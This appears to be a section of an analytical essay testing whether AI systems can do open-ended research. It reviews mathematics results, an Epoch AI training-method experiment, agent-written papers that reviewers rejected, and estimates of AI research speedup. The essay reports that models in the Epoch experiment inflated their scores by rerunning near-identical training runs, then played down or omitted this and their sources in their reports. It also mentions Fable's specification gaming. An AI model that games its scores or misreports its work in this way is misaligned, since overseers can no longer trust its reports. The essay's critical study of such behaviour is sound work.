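The proposal has no results yet, and it has two weaknesses as a test of open-ended inquiry. A language model has read thousands of pages about poker, so the harder level is easy to spoil. The organisers also choose the games, so developers can train an agent on hundreds of rule changes until such changes are routine. Lehman and colleagues make the same criticism of meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. The researcher lists a family of tasks instead of one, but the list can still be incomplete.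 Passing the test would show that an agent adapts quickly, which matters, but it would not require the agent to find a question of its own.

### Experiments as a source of new data

Premise 1 describes a model that trains once and then answers questions, but many AI systems no longer work that way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several that propose ideas and try them out. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model suggests changes to computer programs, and an automatic test scores each result to guide an evolutionary search. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a branching archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it retains agents according to their scores on programming tests.

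This is diversify-and-filter in software. Scoring a program that nobody had written before produces new data, so such a system is not confined to regularities in its training set. But its filter is much narrower than evolution's, because a program in the archive has to do well on a test that people chose, while an organism has to survive whatever happens.

People's minds do not contain undiscovered concepts either. Kay and King wrote that "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel", which is as true for a potter five thousand years ago as for a computer. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes how people cope with an open-ended world by being curious and using hypotheses to guide their exploration, and reports promising attempts to build this into reinforcement learning. If people get new concepts by guessing and testing, defending premise 3 requires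 showing that machines guess or test worse than people with the same question, time and equipment, most of whom would also fail at a hard problem.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case for defenders of the argument. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the recent rate is 16 times as high. Some of the solutions came from AI systems and others from people who relied heavily on them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

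Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea, which a defender might suspect, that machines mostly find counterexamples. Finding one can take speed more than new concepts, since a computer can refute a claim about all whole numbers by trying candidates until one fails.

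A defender can also answer that every theorem follows from axioms in the training data, so mathematics needs nothing that the data lack. But if data "contain" whatever people could derive from them, they contain a great deal that nobody has found, and at least some important inquiry needs nothing else, which counts against premise 2. If data contain only what somebody has written down, the new proofs were not in them, and AI systems have supplied something new. The argument therefore fails for mathematics on either reading.

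In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) objects to counting solved problems at all. He holds that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematical work, and that its product is human understanding. This is a claim about what makes mathematics valuable, and a long machine proof that nobody can follow may add little to what people understand. His objection also points to a limit of the evidence. Mathematicians posed the problems on djbinder's list, so the results do not show that a system can tell which problems deserve attention.

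*Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, then retracted three and revised 14 more within a day. That is a small share, but readers had barely begun checking. The speed of the corrections also shows an advantage mathematics has over most other fields, since a reader can find a faulty step in a proof without waiting for empirical evidence.

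### Inventing a training method

Tests of AI systems on research into AI itself have gone less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent paper in which human researchers had found a better way to train a language model by having it learn from its own mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent an equally good method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

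By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and when the researchers compared results after similar running times and excluded the gain from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance between runs, so if the typical variation is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's true performance. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also included little about the older work behind their methods, although the models' reasoning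 showed they had drawn on it.

The failure to find a new method supports premise 3, but a second part of the experiment complicates that reading. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and showed signs of remembering it, so they already had the missing idea. Astra did best, apparently by rebuilding part of the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 gave up on the method after several bad results. Neither matched the original. If models fall short even when they have the concept, a lack of concepts cannot fully explain the failure.

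The comparison also favours people, because Epoch AI chose a successful paper and left out everyone who worked on training methods that year and found nothing. Giving 20 human researchers the same task and the same 3,000 hours would show how often people succeed.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

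The agents did all the engineering, searching the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The agents did have ideas, and both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on unsuitable data. One had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods, but committed to a single method after five hours. According to a reviewer, the other tried a few signals without success and then made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no signal of that kind could work.

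A program that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded to this sound criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not use it to choose better hypotheses or return to the ideas they had dropped. Still, the agents did supply candidate ideas, which counts against premise 3 as it stands.

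Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that a machine had written them, and the human authors had spent months on the same questions. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the same conference had two committees judge the same submissions, about half the accepted papers would not have been accepted in a second round. Scores of 1 and 2 are too low for this inconsistency to matter much, and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since. The researchers' own summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that some of them blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to a conclusion too early.

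### Faster research with people in charge

Other evidence seems to contradict these results. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

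Research can speed up this much while people still do the open-ended parts. Suppose AI does half the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the slow parts of a process soon determine its overall pace when the other parts speed up. This fits the division of labour in the laboratories. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A twofold overall speedup is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could take over those decisions. If the speedup rose to tenfold, people could be doing at most a tenth of the original work, and it would be much harder to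 argue that machines could not do the open-ended parts.

### What the successes have in common

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is thinner, because the two rejected papers were their first measurement of open-ended research and showing growth would take at least two measurements. Several differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

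| Task | Who set the question | How a bad answer comes to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous open problems | Mathematicians, often decades ago | Someone, or a proof checker, finds a faulty step | 32 of the top 100 solved in six months |
| Training an image classifier quickly | Organisers of a contest | 200 timed runs of each solution | A record, with new ideas |
| Inventing a training method | Epoch AI | Long runs with noisy scores | At best 15% of the human gain |
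| Two unpublished research questions | The papers' authors | Expert judgement of the whole paper | Both rejected |

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier, a program that recognises small pictures, in the shortest time. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly shortened the existing training schedule. Fable introduced new ideas, which counts against premise 3. The title also refers to Fable's specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in the way people score a task.

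A checkable answer cannot fully explain the difference between success and failure, since the training method also had a numerical score. But the two kinds of result differ in how much computing it takes to trust them. A computer can check a formal proof step by step and get the same verdict every time. A score from a long training run takes a lot of computing and depends partly on luck, so a model with a limited budget can test few ideas and may mistake a lucky run for progress.

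The effect is large when good ideas are rare. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A system that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a perfect checker will throw the failures away. Now replace the checker with a reviewer who accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. On average the reviewer will accept

(0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 297) = 32.4

attempts, of which only 2.7 are good. The same source of ideas gives a reliable result in one case, and a pile of papers that are 92% wrong in the other.

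This also explains a mismatch in the evidence. The count of solved problems leaves out those that AI systems tried and failed to solve, while the research tests count every attempt. People can safely ignore the failures in mathematics because they can recognise them, but a laboratory that ran 300 research agents would have to find the three good papers among the results.

Having a fixed space of solutions distinguishes the two kinds of task less well. In one sense both have one, because proofs and training methods are both texts in a formal language, with endless possible texts in each case. But mathematical definitions determine what counts as a solution. The proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2 covers every fraction, including those nobody has written down, because mathematicians have defined exactly what a fraction is. The engineer who reserved a probability for "something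 else" wrong with the pump had no such definition of the possibilities, and neither does a company wondering how its competitors might respond.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong as it stands. Current systems produce new ideas, and where an easy and reliable test exists they sometimes find ideas that people had missed for decades. In recent evaluations, they did badly at deciding which ideas deserve more work when no such test exists, and at questioning whether an early result was good enough. A defender could rewrite the premise to say that learned systems cannot supply that judgement, but this would be a claim about their present skill. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on such research than models of a year ago would have.

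In all of these experiments, people chose the question. Testing how well a machine chooses questions would require a way to score them, and the value of a question often becomes clear only after years of work on it. If an agent proposed 50 research projects today, judging them might take a decade. Human researchers face the same delay, and they also disagree about which projects are worth funding.
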